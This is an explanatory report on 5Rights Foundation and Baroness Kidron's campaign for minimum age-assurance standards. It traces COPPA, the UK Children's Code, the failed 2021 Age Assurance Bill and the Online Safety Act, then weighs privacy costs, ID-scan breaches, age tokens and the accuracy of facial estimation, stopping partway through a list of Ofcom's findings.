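# 5Rights, Baroness Kidron and minimum standards for age assurance

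## Why 5Rights wants online services to recognise children

5Rights Foundation is a British charity that campaigns for children's rights in the digital world. Beeban Kidron, a former film director who sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher (a member without a party), founded it and led it from 2012 until Sir Peter Wanless took over as chair in 2025. The charity makes its case for finding out which users are children in *But how do they know it is a child?* (2021). It published the first version in March 2021 and an update in October. *Age Assurance and the new regulatory landscape* (2021) attributes the update to a UK code on children's data, which had come into force in September, and a draft Online Safety Bill, which the government had published in May.

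Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range, however certain the result. Age verification is a form of age assurance that gives high certainty and relies on hard identifiers, which are documents or official records such as a passport or an entry in an official database. Age estimation calculates a likely age or age range, for example from a face. Age inference estimates age from a user's behaviour and data on a service; 5Rights called this profiling and counted it as a kind of estimation. The weakest form is self-declaration, in which the user states a birth date or ticks a box and the service does not check.

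The umbrella term "age assurance" grew out of a government project on recognising child users, led by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and carried out by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In DCMS's *VoCO (Verification of Children Online) Phase 2 Report* (2020), the researchers defined the term broadly so that discussion could move beyond blocking children to improving what they find online.

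### COPPA and the age of 13

The US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. It applies to services directed to children under 13, and to any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. Both must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting the information. The age limit was a compromise, as Senator Ed Markey, who helped to pass the law, had wanted to require parental consent up to 16. He later said of 13, "It was too young and I knew it was too young then," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

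5Rights Foundation blamed COPPA for making 13 the effective age of adulthood online, because the largest platforms are American and other countries copied the law. This left teenagers from 13 to 17 without specific protection. 5Rights also argued that the law's knowledge test gave companies a reason not to find out which users were children. The test requires actual knowledge, meaning direct awareness of a fact, rather than constructive knowledge, which covers what a company would have found out by making the usual inquiries. A general-audience service could therefore accept whatever birth date a child typed and say that it did not know the user was a child. 5Rights sometimes wrongly implied that the test governed every service, when services directed to children are covered whatever they know. But the incentive does exist for general-audience services, where most children spend most of their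 time online.

DCMS had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, calling the effect an unintended consequence of the law. A ten-year-old told its researchers how he had opened an account: "I scrolled to 1901 and they let me on." Egelman (2023) argued in *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA* that the actual knowledge standard discourages platforms from checking who uses their services, although they have the information to do so. He also found an average of only two enforcement actions a year.

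The law is stricter than 5Rights suggested with the phrase "sanctioned blindness". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces COPPA, treats wilful disregard as actual knowledge, as Georgetown Law (2025) students noted in a study of a similar rule in Colorado. A company that ignores clear evidence that a user is a child is therefore already liable. The FTC has declined to go further and adopt a constructive knowledge standard.

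Until recently COPPA also deterred services from checking ages because a check may itself collect a child's data before a parent has consented. In February 2026 the FTC's *COPPA* policy statement removed much of that risk for general-audience services and for mixed-audience services, which are directed partly but not primarily to children. The FTC will not take action against them for collecting data without parental consent to determine age, provided that they collect and use it only for that purpose, delete it promptly and keep it secure. They must also tell parents and children what they collect, vet any outside company that receives it, and take reasonable steps to see that the method is accurate. (The FTC uses "age verification" here for estimation and inference too.) The commissioners voted 2–0 for the statement, and the FTC plans to review the COPPA Rule itself. A service that learns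 that a user is 11 still acquires actual knowledge that the user is a child, and must then meet all of COPPA's requirements for children's data.

### Pornography checks and the Children's Code

Britain's first attempt at compulsory age checks was Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, which would have required commercial pornography sites to keep out under-18s. The government set 15 July 2019 as the starting date. On 20 June, the responsible minister apologised to the House of Commons because his department had failed to notify the European Commission of the guidance on age checks. He expected a delay of about six months (Wright, 2019, *2019 Statement on Online Pornography Age Verification*). His successor dropped the scheme, saying that the planned online harms law would pursue the same aim more coherently and that the 2017 Act did not cover social media (Morgan, 2019, *2019 Statement on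 Online Harms*). Parliament repealed Part 3 through section 212 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023).

5Rights Foundation attributed this mainly to concerns about privacy. Campaigners feared that users would have to hand their identities to pornography companies, and the public did not trust anyone with the data. UK Parliament's *Minister questioned on the future of age verification for online pornography* (2019) includes those objections and the complaint that users could get round the checks with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, but neither minister gave them as the reason. 5Rights also stated that the guidance never came before Parliament, whereas Wright told MPs that the government had laid it the previous autumn. These details do not affect the lesson the charity drew from the episode, which was that years of argument over pornography had led people to think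 of age assurance as a way of keeping children out.

The Age Appropriate Design Code, usually known as the Children's Code, sets data protection standards for online services that children are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, enforces it. LSE, where Kidron chairs a research centre, credits her with the amendment that created the Code during the passage of the Data Protection Act 2018. The ICO's *Age appropriate application* explains the Code's third standard, under which a service can either establish users' ages with a certainty that matches the risks of its data processing or apply the Code's protections to all users.

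The service first assesses what its data processing could do to children, then asks how sure it is of its users' ages. If it is sure enough, it may apply the protections only to children. Otherwise, it can reduce the risks, improve its age checks or apply the protections to all users. The ICO acknowledged a tension between age checks and data protection law, because the checks can involve more intrusive data collection, but held that the two are compatible where designers build privacy in from the start. The duty became firmer on 5 February 2026. Since then, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide for businesses, such services have had to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they choose their technical and organisational measures. The ICO is now reviewing its age assurance guidance in light of the Data (Use and Access)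 Act.

### The argument of the 2021 report

Kidron began her preface by pointing out that many companies already hold a detailed picture of each user's interests, location, relationships, income and sexuality. She found it "perplexing" that they called it difficult, impossible or intrusive to identify children by age. 5Rights Foundation attributed their reluctance to the responsibilities they would take on once they knew which users were children.

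Later evidence partly supports her. The Georgetown Law students examined the game platform Roblox, the video service TikTok and the chatbot service Character.AI. All three asked for a birth date at sign-up. Across the platforms, the students also found age fields in data sent to servers, features restricted by age, and advertising tools that can target an age range. Their sample was small. Much of this information is also based on the birth date the user typed, so a platform may know much less about children who lied about their age than about those who told the truth.

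5Rights Foundation replied to the privacy objection that age is only one attribute of identity. British opposition to identity cards, which led Parliament to repeal the Identity Cards Act in 2011, had influenced the debate, but a service rarely needs to know who someone is to know how old they are. The charity conceded that companies often collect more data than they need. It wanted rules against this, but did not think it was a reason for services not to recognise children.

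Another common objection is that children lie about their age. 5Rights answered that they had no better option, and would have less reason to lie if giving their true age brought more privacy and less commercial pressure. It added that children need boundaries, that shops, not children, are held responsible for illegal alcohol sales, and that the technology already existed. But 5Rights offered no trial to show that children would lie less, and a child whose true age would bar them from a service would still have reason to lie.

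5Rights says age assurance is "not a silver bullet". Knowing that a user is 12 protects the child only if the service then acts, for example by turning off location tracking, private messages from strangers or targeted advertising. A service can often make those changes for all users instead of checking ages, an approach known as mixed-audience design. Where a check is needed, it should be stricter when the risk is higher. 5Rights sorted risks into content, contact, conduct and contract. Contract risks are commercial pressures such as hidden costs and misuse of data. The charity stressed that risks add up, so public profiles combined with direct messages are more dangerous than either alone.

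### Ten approaches, as they stood in 2021

The DCMS researchers had assessed more than 30 sources of data about age, from passports to a user's choice of words. 5Rights Foundation grouped age assurance methods into ten approaches, one of which has three variants. Services often combine approaches.

| Approach | What happens | 5Rights' verdict in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-declaration | User states a birth date or ticks a box | Fit only for low-risk, unintrusive services |
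| 2. Hard identifiers | User shows a document, or the service consults a record | High assurance, but threatens privacy and may exclude people without papers |
| 3. Biometrics | Software analyses a face, voice, gait or typing | Very low to very high assurance; needs standards and independent audits |
| 4. Profiling and inference | Service works out age from behaviour and data | Little friction, but far too much data collection |
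| 5. Capacity testing | User solves a puzzle or language task | Needs little data; unsuitable where exact age matters |
| 6. Cross-account authentication | User logs in through an account elsewhere | Convenient, but assurance unknown; strengthens dominant companies |
| 7a. Digital identity | User shares details from a digital wallet | High assurance, but tends to reveal more than age |
| 7b. Business-to-business checks | Service passes details to a checking company | Easy for the user, but opaque and prone to excess sharing |
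| 7c. Age tokens | Credential carries only an age, a range or a pass or fail | Minimal data; too few trusted institutions offer them |
| 8. Account holder confirmation | An adult vouches for the child's age | May suit younger children; can cost older ones their privacy |
| 9. Device or operating system controls | Phone or system applies child settings | Good baseline, but leaves too much to private companies |
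| 10. Flagging | Users report others who seem too young | An extra layer at most, and it comes late |

Facial estimation, which belongs to the third approach, calculates a person's age without identifying them, unlike facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Developers train the system on a large set of faces. GoBubble, a social network for children, used one made by the company Yoti. The child entered a birthday and took a selfie, the software compared the estimated age with the declared one, and the operators deleted the picture at once. This method does not require documents from the user. But 5Rights Foundation reported that it was less accurate for younger children, that some systems had failed on very light or very dark skin, and that nobody yet knew how well it worked for children with disabilities or facial differences. Errors matter most near a legal limit,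 where a small one can class a child as an adult. One remedy is to set a challenge age above the limit and require further proof from anyone who appears younger than that. Yoti did something similar for the social network Yubo, asking for a document from anyone whose estimated age was under 25.

Inference needs no separate step from the user. In July 2021 Facebook announced that it would look for signs such as the age mentioned in birthday messages and the ages given on linked accounts. Someone who claims to be 16 but mostly watches cartoons for small children may face a further check. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection official, suggested that such methods might fail to tell a 9-year-old from a 10-year-old but should be able to tell a 9-year-old from a 13-year-old. 5Rights accepted that inference could catch false declarations. It objected that the service must first watch the child,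 perhaps for a long time on a product unfit for them, and that profiling presents an "almost insuperable problem" of unwanted data collection and surveillance. The ICO was more permissive, allowing inference if the service tells users beforehand, gathers the minimum data and uses the results for nothing else.

The charity's arguments are in tension, because Kidron's opening point relies on the profiles that companies have built, while the verdict on the fourth approach condemns building them. 5Rights Foundation responded that services should limit new profiling for age assurance, but that if the data they already hold indicate that a user is a child, they have constructive knowledge of this and must treat the user as one. That would reverse the incentive under COPPA, and Egelman has recommended the same change in American law.

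Age tokens come closest to the charity's ideal. An issuer establishes a person's age once and gives them a credential. A service that asks for it learns only that the holder is, for example, over 16. A token is as reliable as the check behind it, so one based on a self-declared birth date proves little. 5Rights imagined schools and doctors' surgeries as issuers because they already know children's ages, but in 2021 they did not offer tokens, and most companies wanted more data than a token would give them. DCMS had tried a related idea, in which several platforms relied on a single check of a child's age band, and found it workable. The researchers thought it still needed further trials and a way to secure trust between the participants on a large scale.

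Cross-account login looks similar, because one company relies on information another holds. 5Rights Foundation tested it on OnlyFans, a subscription service restricted to adults. It logged in through a Google account with a stated age of 13 and was able to open an OnlyFans account. Google held a birth date that should have barred the user, but either OnlyFans never received it or nobody acted on it. The charity suspected that such logins were used more to collect data than to establish age. This was a single test in 2021, and it covered only opening an account. People who wanted to sell content on OnlyFans had to submit a document and a selfie.

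### The eleven common standards

5Rights Foundation scored the approaches against its standards, both as companies then used them and as they might look if they met the highest bar. It called the current state "a sea of known unknowns in amber" and added that many of the ambers could be red. It wanted every system to meet eleven standards, whatever its technology:

1. Preserve privacy.
2. Be proportionate to risk and purpose.
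3. Be easy for children to use.
4. Enhance children's experiences as well as restrict them.
5. Offer a high level of security.
6. Offer ways to challenge a decision and obtain redress.
7. Be accessible and inclusive.
8. Be transparent and accountable.
9. Anticipate that children do not always tell the truth.
10. Adhere to agreed standards.
11. Respect children's rights.

Providers were to meet all of the standards, which is harder than it looks. The first standard includes data minimisation, the legal principle that a service may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. This often conflicts with making age checks effective. A passport proves somebody's age, but a child can borrow one, so a careful service also needs a face scan or another person's word to link the document to the user. Each addition strengthens the check but also increases the amount of sensitive data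 the service holds.

Ease of use involves a similar trade-off, because the simplest check for a child, a tick box, is also the easiest to cheat. 5Rights Foundation therefore wanted some friction to remain, partly so that children would notice when they were crossing a boundary. Inclusion is also difficult, since requiring passports excludes children without papers, while facial estimation includes them but may misjudge some faces more than others. Redress can conflict with privacy. If a service deletes a selfie immediately, it cannot re-examine the image when a user disputes the result, and the obvious second check is a document.

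The charity resolves these conflicts by making checks proportionate to risk. A newsletter needs little or no checking, while a service that could expose a child to extreme violence or to anonymous adults must use the most accurate methods available and correspondingly strong security. 5Rights set no maximum error rate or data retention period, leaving such details to law and regulation. It asked the government for a statutory code before the Online Safety Bill became law, and Kidron had already introduced a Private Member's Bill in May 2021 to make minimum standards binding.

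## The Age Assurance Bill and its fate in Parliament

Kidron introduced the Age Assurance (Minimum Standards) Bill in the House of Lords on 27 May 2021, as a Private Member's Bill rather than a government one. It would have required Ofcom, the communications regulator, to publish minimum standards for age assurance. Any age assurance system operated in the UK, or used with a consumer service, would have had to meet them. The Bill defined such a system as one that purports to estimate or verify the age or age range of users, according to the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *14th Report of Session 2021–22* (2021).

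The Bill did not specify who had to check ages. Lord Gilbert of Panteg, a Conservative who supported the Bill, pointed out that it only set rules for a technology that companies were already using. Its standards would therefore not have applied to the 80% of pornography sites that Kidron said had no age barrier at all, "not even a tick box", which she called a travesty. The Bill would have mattered more to social networks with a minimum age of 13, which already asked users for a birth date, because a birth-date form arguably purports to establish age.

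### Standards and enforcement

Parallel Parliament's *Age Assurance (Minimum Standards) Bill [HL]* (2021) reproduces Kidron's speech at second reading, the first full debate on a bill, in which she described most of the standards. They closely follow the eleven in her charity's report of the same year, except that the Bill made effectiveness a separate requirement. The Bill also barred companies from using information collected for age assurance for any other purpose. On proportionality, Kidron thought it foolish to demand a passport from a child who wanted "to explore the world of Peppa Pig".

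In her 2021 PoliticsHome article, *The Age Assurance Bill will enforce much needed protections for children online*, Kidron wrote that the Bill contained eleven principles and that age checks must not block children from services they have a right to use. Like the report, the Bill let companies choose the technology.

Clause 3 would have required the Secretary of State to make regulations giving Ofcom enforcement powers equivalent to those of the ICO under Part 6 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The ICO can demand information, order an organisation to do or stop doing something, search premises and seize documents. It can also impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Part 6 makes it a crime to make false statements to the ICO or keep information from it.

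The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether bills give ministers too much power to make law, objected to this clause. Part 6 has some 40 sections and two schedules, all of which went through Parliament as part of a bill. Kidron's Bill would have let a minister create a comparable regime by regulations. Both Houses would have had to approve them, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. The committee therefore wanted the powers written into the Bill. It did not object to the standards, and acknowledged that private members draft their bills without the officials and lawyers who help ministers. But its proposal would have made a short bill much longer when Kidron was asking the House to pass it quickly and without amendment.

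### The second reading

The Lords debated the Bill on 19 November 2021, and every speaker except the minister supported it. Kidron expected the minister to mention a voluntary standard for companies that provide age checks. She argued that "a voluntary standard needs volunteers", and that it would improve responsible companies but leave the others as they were. She also expected him to tell her to wait for the Online Safety Bill. Her answer was that the draft of that bill contained no mandatory code on age assurance, and that even if Parliament added one, it could not operate before 2024. By then, a child who was 11 when Parliament passed the Digital Economy Act in 2017 would be an adult.

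Kidron's argument about volunteers also applies to her own Bill, though less strongly, because a company could avoid the standards by not checking ages at all. Other laws would have had to require age checks. Some of her figures were also inconsistent. She told peers that about 400,000 ten-year-olds, half of the age group, were on TikTok, but her PoliticsHome article gave the same number for ten-year-olds on all social media and put the share at 40%.

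Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative who had worked in food retailing, compared age assurance with alcohol sales. When she was a teenager, nobody was punished for selling her a beer. The law had since begun to punish staff and owners who sell alcohol to children, and the trade had responded with schemes such as Think 25, under which staff ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25. An earlier version used 21, but an 18-year-old is hard to tell from a 21-year-old. Harding added that adults had not lost privacy or access to alcohol.

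Her comparison supports a legal duty to keep children out more than it supports standards for checking age, and the Bill contained only the standards. A better argument for the Bill was her point that software companies release improvements in small steps. She thought Parliament should do the same by passing the part that was ready instead of waiting for one enormous law.

Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, a crossbencher, had asked a year 8 class at Westminster Academy to discuss the Bill. The pupils knew the risks of unsuitable content, but they worried about losing access to social media and therefore to friends. They expected some people to get round the checks with somebody else's device or documents. They also raised "consent fatigue" and freedom of speech. Finlay took these concerns to Kidron and concluded that the pupils saw the Bill as a restriction on themselves because providers had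 always put the responsibility on the young. This only partly answered their concerns, because pupils in year 8 are 12 or 13, and a social network that enforced its own minimum age would have to remove some of them.

The main opposition came from outside Parliament. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, predicted in *Age verification in the Online Safety Bill* that the government's legislation would force almost every service with user content to check ages. It feared that Kidron's standards would legitimise such widespread checks by making them look safe and ethical. It also thought her Bill was unlikely to pass.

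### The government's case

Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, a junior minister at DCMS, said that the government fully agreed with the Bill's objectives. He said that age assurance had to be private, secure, effective and inclusive, and that regulators needed standards as benchmarks. But he thought the Online Safety Bill was a better way to achieve this. Under that Bill, Ofcom would include steps on age assurance in its codes of practice, and companies would have to follow a code or show that they had achieved an equivalent outcome.

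Parkinson objected that several of Kidron's standards duplicated data protection law. He said that the Children's Code already required "sufficient and meaningful information" for users and that existing rules covered data security. He was right on both points, but Kidron's standards also covered whether a check can tell a 12-year-old from an adult. Data protection law deals much less with that than with how companies handle data. In line with his reasoning, the Online Safety Act later left most privacy rules to existing law. The Open Rights Group has since criticised this arrangement for giving age assurance no minimum standard.

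Parkinson also feared that the Bill would create a confusing split by making Ofcom responsible for matters the ICO already oversaw. Kidron had argued that online services run on data, so the two regulators would have to work together under any law. That has proved true under the Act, where Ofcom judges whether an age check is effective enough and the ICO judges whether it handles data lawfully. A company that checks ages may therefore answer to both, and the two regulators have issued a joint statement on how their rules fit together. A service with age assurance duties under the Act needs a highly effective process, while one that sets its own minimum age should use an effective age gate to avoid processing children's data unlawfully. Parkinson's narrower point still holds, since Ofcom does not enforce a second set of privacy standards alongside the ICO's.

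His objections about risk and foreign companies were stronger. Kidron's Bill required checks to be proportionate to risk but did not make services assess their risks. Powers modelled on the ICO's would also have left Ofcom with no way to block a foreign site that ignored a fine. The Online Safety Act filled both gaps. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them, and Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also ask a court to cut off a service's payments, advertising or access to UK users.

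Parkinson had less to offer on delay. He listed interim codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse, guidance on safe design and a media literacy strategy, all of them voluntary, and mentioned an international standard for age assurance that was still in development. Ministers were also interested in bringing parts of the Online Safety Bill forward. The first age assurance duties took effect in January 2025, later than the date Kidron had complained about. Her Bill might have produced standards sooner, but it contained no duty to check ages, so the standards would have improved only the checks that companies chose to make or that other laws required.

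### From the Bill to the 2023 amendments

The Lords gave the Bill a second reading and sent it to a Committee of the Whole House, where any peer can propose changes. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had urged peers not to table amendments so that the Bill could skip this stage, but a list of amendments appeared on 21 February 2022. According to UK Parliament's *Age Assurance (Minimum Standards) Bill [HL]* (2021), the Bill ran out of time when the session ended in April 2022, rather than being defeated by peers or withdrawn by Kidron.

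By then the argument had moved to the Online Safety Bill. A joint committee of both Houses that included Kidron had recommended that Ofcom set minimum standards for age assurance and limit the data companies could ask for. It wanted a mandatory code within three to six months of the Bill becoming law. The *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022) said that Ofcom could name industry standards in its codes. The government knew of no precedent for binding codes and considered limits on data collection a matter for the ICO. It agreed to add a duty on sites that publish their own pornography, which the draft Bill had left out.

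5Rights Foundation's *Online Safety Bill briefing* (2022) rejected reliance on voluntary industry standards. The charity wanted Ofcom to start work immediately on a code with binding standards of efficacy, security and privacy. It warned that children would otherwise wait another three years, and they waited slightly longer than that for most of the duties.

In April 2023 Kidron tried again, proposing amendments with Lord Bethell, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara and the Bishop of Oxford. Their text, printed in the Barnardo's *Online Safety Briefing* (2023), reuses the wording about "sufficient and meaningful information" that Parkinson had quoted from the 2021 Bill, but adds the duty that Bill lacked. A provider would have needed some confidence in its users' ages if the law or its own terms required it to know them, or if children were likely to use the service and come to harm there. For pornography,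 the check would have had to establish "beyond reasonable doubt" that the user was not a child. Ofcom would have had six months to issue guidance, and the rules would have taken effect within a year.

The government did not adopt this package, but it made concessions. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* amendment papers from July 2023 include Parkinson's own proposals to require some services to use age verification or age estimation. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2023), one peer praised the government's amendments for leaving "no sliding scales". The Bill became law on 26 October 2023. Instead of proof beyond reasonable doubt, the Act requires a check that is "highly effective at correctly determining whether or not a particular user is a child".

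### Kidron's standards and the Online Safety Act

The Act requires highly effective age assurance for pornography. User-to-user services must also use it for content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, unless they ban such content for everyone. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) gives 17 January 2025 as the starting date for services that publish their own pornography (Part 5 of the Act). The duties on user-to-user services, including those with pornography that users upload, took effect on 25 July 2025.

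Users completed 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to RPC's *Online Safety*, a law firm's summary of an Ofcom review. Neither the Children's Code nor years of voluntary guidance had produced checking on that scale. This suggests that the duty to check ages, which Kidron's 2021 Bill did not include, mattered more than the standards it proposed.

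Schedule 4 of the Act contains principles on age assurance that resemble many of Kidron's standards. Ofcom must take them into account when deciding what its codes should recommend, but they do not bind services directly, and a service may depart from a code if it can show that it meets its duties in another way. The table combines the standards Kidron described in 2021 with the fuller list in the 2023 amendments, and marks such principles as guidance.

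| Kidron's standard | Treatment in the Online Safety Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Schedule 4 principle; "highly effective" checks for pornography and some other content | Binding for that content, otherwise guidance |
| Does not rely only on the user's word | Self-declaration does not count as age verification or estimation | Binding |
| Lets users challenge a result | User-to-user and search services must handle complaints about wrong ages | Binding on those services, but not under Part 5 |
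| Gives clear information | Services must explain publicly how they restrict children's access | Binding |
| Proportionate to risk | Schedule 4: more effective checks for higher risks | Guidance |
| Suited to a child's age and capacity | Schedule 4: easy to use for children of different ages and needs | Guidance |
| Accessible and inclusive | Schedule 4: works for all users, whatever their characteristics | Guidance, alongside equality law |
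| Does not unduly restrict children's access | Schedule 4: balance between risk and freedom of expression | Guidance |
| Avoids repeated checks (2023 only) | Schedule 4: interoperability between kinds of age assurance | Guidance |
| Private, with minimal data | Services must have regard to privacy law; Schedule 4 refers to the Children's Code | Left to data protection law |
| No other use of the data | No separate rule | Left to data protection law |
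| Secure | No separate rule | Left to data protection law |

Ofcom defines "highly effective" by four criteria, listed in Bristows' *Age Assurance under Part 5 OSA* as technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. An accurate method gives correct results in tests, and a robust one also works in real conditions, including when children try simple tricks. A reliable method gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence, and a fair one avoids bias between groups of users. Facial age estimation, credit card checks and matching a face to photo ID can all qualify. Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* distinguishes the method from the process, which covers the whole age check from start to finish, so good software is not enough if a service uses it badly.

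The criteria of accuracy, robustness and reliability give detail to Kidron's demand for effectiveness, and the fairness criterion covers part of her demand for inclusion. None of the four limits what data a company may collect or how long it may keep them. The criteria are guidance on a binding duty, so a service that ignores them risks being found to have broken the law. Under Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, pornography providers must also keep a written record of how they have complied, including how they had regard to privacy law. This is weaker than a privacy criterion because it requires providers to consider privacy and document it but sets no privacy standard of its own.

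### The IEEE and ISO standards

Schedule 4 also allows Ofcom's codes to refer to technical standards, and two international bodies have produced such standards. In 2024 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted standard 2089.1 on online age verification, which sets out processes for verifying or estimating a user's age or age range. 5Rights' influence is clearest in the parent standard, IEEE 2089 of 2021, a framework for age-appropriate services that is based, according to its title, on the "5Rights Principles for Children". 5Rights Foundation (2026) welcomed the newer standard but added that many companies still fail to account for children on their services.

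In 2021, Parkinson cited the development of an international standard as a reason not to support Kidron's Bill. It became ISO/IEC 27566, a voluntary standard whose first part, a general framework for age assurance systems, came out in 2025.

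## What age checks cost in privacy and how often they err

To keep children out, a service has to check adults as well. Privacy campaigners therefore judge age assurance by how it affects everyone, and some reject it altogether. Hancock (2025) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued in *Privacy is For the Children (Too)* that age verification will not keep children safe and that it confines both adults and young people to what governments consider appropriate.

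Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, is more concerned with the data. In *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026), he argued that age verification always ends up as identity verification. A leak of millions of driving licences that week had convinced him that "there is no safe age verification". His argument applies beyond one careless firm. If millions of people must show documents or faces to many companies, some of those companies will leak the data, and people cannot change their faces afterwards.

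Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) assessed the main age assurance methods in *Age Assurance Online*, a paper for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre. They found that the most common systems make users either identify themselves or send a picture of their face to a checking company. Users may never have dealt with that company before, and they have no real alternative if they want to use the service.

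Open Rights Group makes a narrower complaint about British law in *Regulating Age Verification*, published as the Online Safety Act's main duties took effect in July 2025. It argues that the Act sets no minimum privacy standard for age-check firms, which leaves platforms to choose between them on commercial grounds. A platform may pick the cheapest firm, which may spend little on security or make money from users' data. Data protection law still applies, but the group says the ICO rarely enforces it except against spam and cold calling, so a firm that breaks the rules runs little financial risk.

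### Where Kidron and her critics agree

Kidron and 5Rights Foundation answered the privacy objection by arguing that people can prove their age without revealing their identity, and that binding rules should stop companies from collecting too much data. Open Rights Group had feared that Kidron's standards would make widespread checks look safe, but it now agrees that binding rules are needed. In 2025 it called on Parliament to require strong security, minimal data collection and short retention, and to ban using the data for anything but age checks. It also wants users to be able to choose a checking firm they trust, and a certification body to approve every firm that does checks under the Act. Apart from certification, most of these proposals were in Kidron's Bill or her 2023 amendments.

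They still disagree about how many checks there should be. Kidron wants services to recognise children and treat them differently, which may require some form of age assurance on many ordinary services. Open Rights Group wants the law to confine checks to a few closely defined uses, because it thinks that checking adults before they can use particular features or see certain content restricts free expression too much. Masnick would reject even a certified system, and Open Rights Group concedes that a compulsory standard would not remove the effect on privacy or ensure that checks work.

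Companies' accounts to Ofcom suggest that they still protect privacy to some extent despite commercial motives, but that practice varies. Ofcom questioned 32 services for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), and 21 said that they kept little or no personal data from checks. One pornography service said that its supplier kept face images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media service said that it usually kept data for 72 hours, and never for more than 30 days. Two others said that they processed the data on the user's device. These are all self-reported practices, and such a wide range of retention periods is to be expected because no rule sets a maximum.

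### Two breaches

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that intruders had accessed user data through a customer-service contractor. According to Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025), the data included government photo IDs from users who had appealed a decision about their age. Ofcom names the contractor as 5CA and says ID photos of about 70,000 users may have leaked.

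This breach did involve online age checks, but the documents came from appeals, not from the first check. It shows the conflict between redress and privacy in Kidron's standards, since a document that staff review by hand must be stored for a time. Apparently referring to the same incident, the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, told Ofcom that the contractor's system was not designed for sensitive data and that collecting less data would have reduced the harm.

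The leak that prompted Masnick's article was far larger. On 1 September 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a dark web marketplace was selling access to more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reported that the identity verification firm IDScan had confirmed a breach of its cloud platform. The firm said the data might include names and licence numbers, but did not say how many customers the breach had affected. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, put the total at over 170 million scans of all kinds of ID. Both figures count scans rather than people, and a business may scan the same card more than once.

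McConvey linked the IDScan breach to the scanning of physical cards, not to online age checks, so it is weaker evidence against online checks than Masnick suggested. It still shows the risk of storing many identity documents, and an online checking firm that kept its scans would run the same risk. A firm that estimated age on the user's phone and kept nothing would avoid it.

### How an age token works

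Age tokens are the best support for Kidron's claim that people can prove their age without revealing who they are. A simple token works like this:

1. The user proves their age once to an issuer, such as a bank or a checking company.
2. The issuer writes a short digital statement, for example "over 18", and signs it with a code that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check.
3. The user's phone stores the signed token.
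4. When a service asks for proof of age, the phone sends the token.
5. The service checks the signature and the expiry date, then lets the user in.

The service never sees the passport, but if each token has its own serial number, the service and the issuer can compare records and work out who visited. If the service contacts the issuer to confirm a token, the issuer also learns where the holder is using it. Rescorla and colleagues found a similar weakness in the systems now widely used. The checking company learns who the user is and which service they want, while the service learns only whether they are old enough. Nothing technical stops the two from pooling what they know, and the user cannot tell whether they have.

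A zero-knowledge proof removes this weakness. The phone uses cryptography to prove that it holds a valid credential for someone over 18, without sending the credential itself.

| Who | Simple token with a serial number | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Knows who the user is, and may learn which services they visit | Knows who the user is, but not where they use the proof |
| Service | Learns that the user is over 18, and can recognise the token next time | Learns only that the user is over 18 |
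| Issuer and service together | Can match a name to a visit | Have no serial number to match |
| Attacker who robs the issuer | Gets any documents or records it kept | Gets any documents or records it kept |
| Attacker who robs the service | Gets tokens and a record of use, but no documents | Gets a record of use, but no documents |

Even the stronger design hides only what passes through the age check, so a social network may still know a user's name from their account. Someone who steals or borrows an unlocked phone may be able to use the token on it. A face scan at every use would prevent that, but would bring back some of the intrusion that tokens are meant to avoid.

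Kidron was right that the technology can separate age from identity, but few people use such systems yet. Twelve of the 19 pornography services that Ofcom examined offered digital identity services, some of which let users reuse a check elsewhere. Digital identity services accounted for only 2% of completed checks on pornography services. One provider removed the option after a week because users were giving up partway through.

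### How accurate the checks are

Facial age estimation made up 68% of completed checks on the pornography services in Ofcom's sample. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software independently, has recorded a mean error of 3.08 years. *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip*, by the Canadian law professor Geist (2026), puts the error of the best algorithms at nearly two years for teenagers. These are averages, so some estimates are much further out. They also do not show how many 17-year-olds a system would pass as adults, which depends on both the software and the estimated age required to pass.

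Rescorla and colleagues concluded that facial estimation cannot reliably tell whether someone is just above or just below an age limit, though anyone with a camera can use it. Government IDs are accurate, but many people, especially children, do not have one. The researchers found no method good enough to use alone.

Ofcom's report is the best evidence on how British services use these methods. It covers 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services, mostly between July and November 2025. The sample is not representative, and the report deals only with checks at 18. It found three main weaknesses:

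- **Challenge ages.** Just under two-thirds of the services that used facial estimation set a challenge age, most often 21. Almost all the pornography services that used it did so, but four of the five social media services that put age checks in front of adult content did not.
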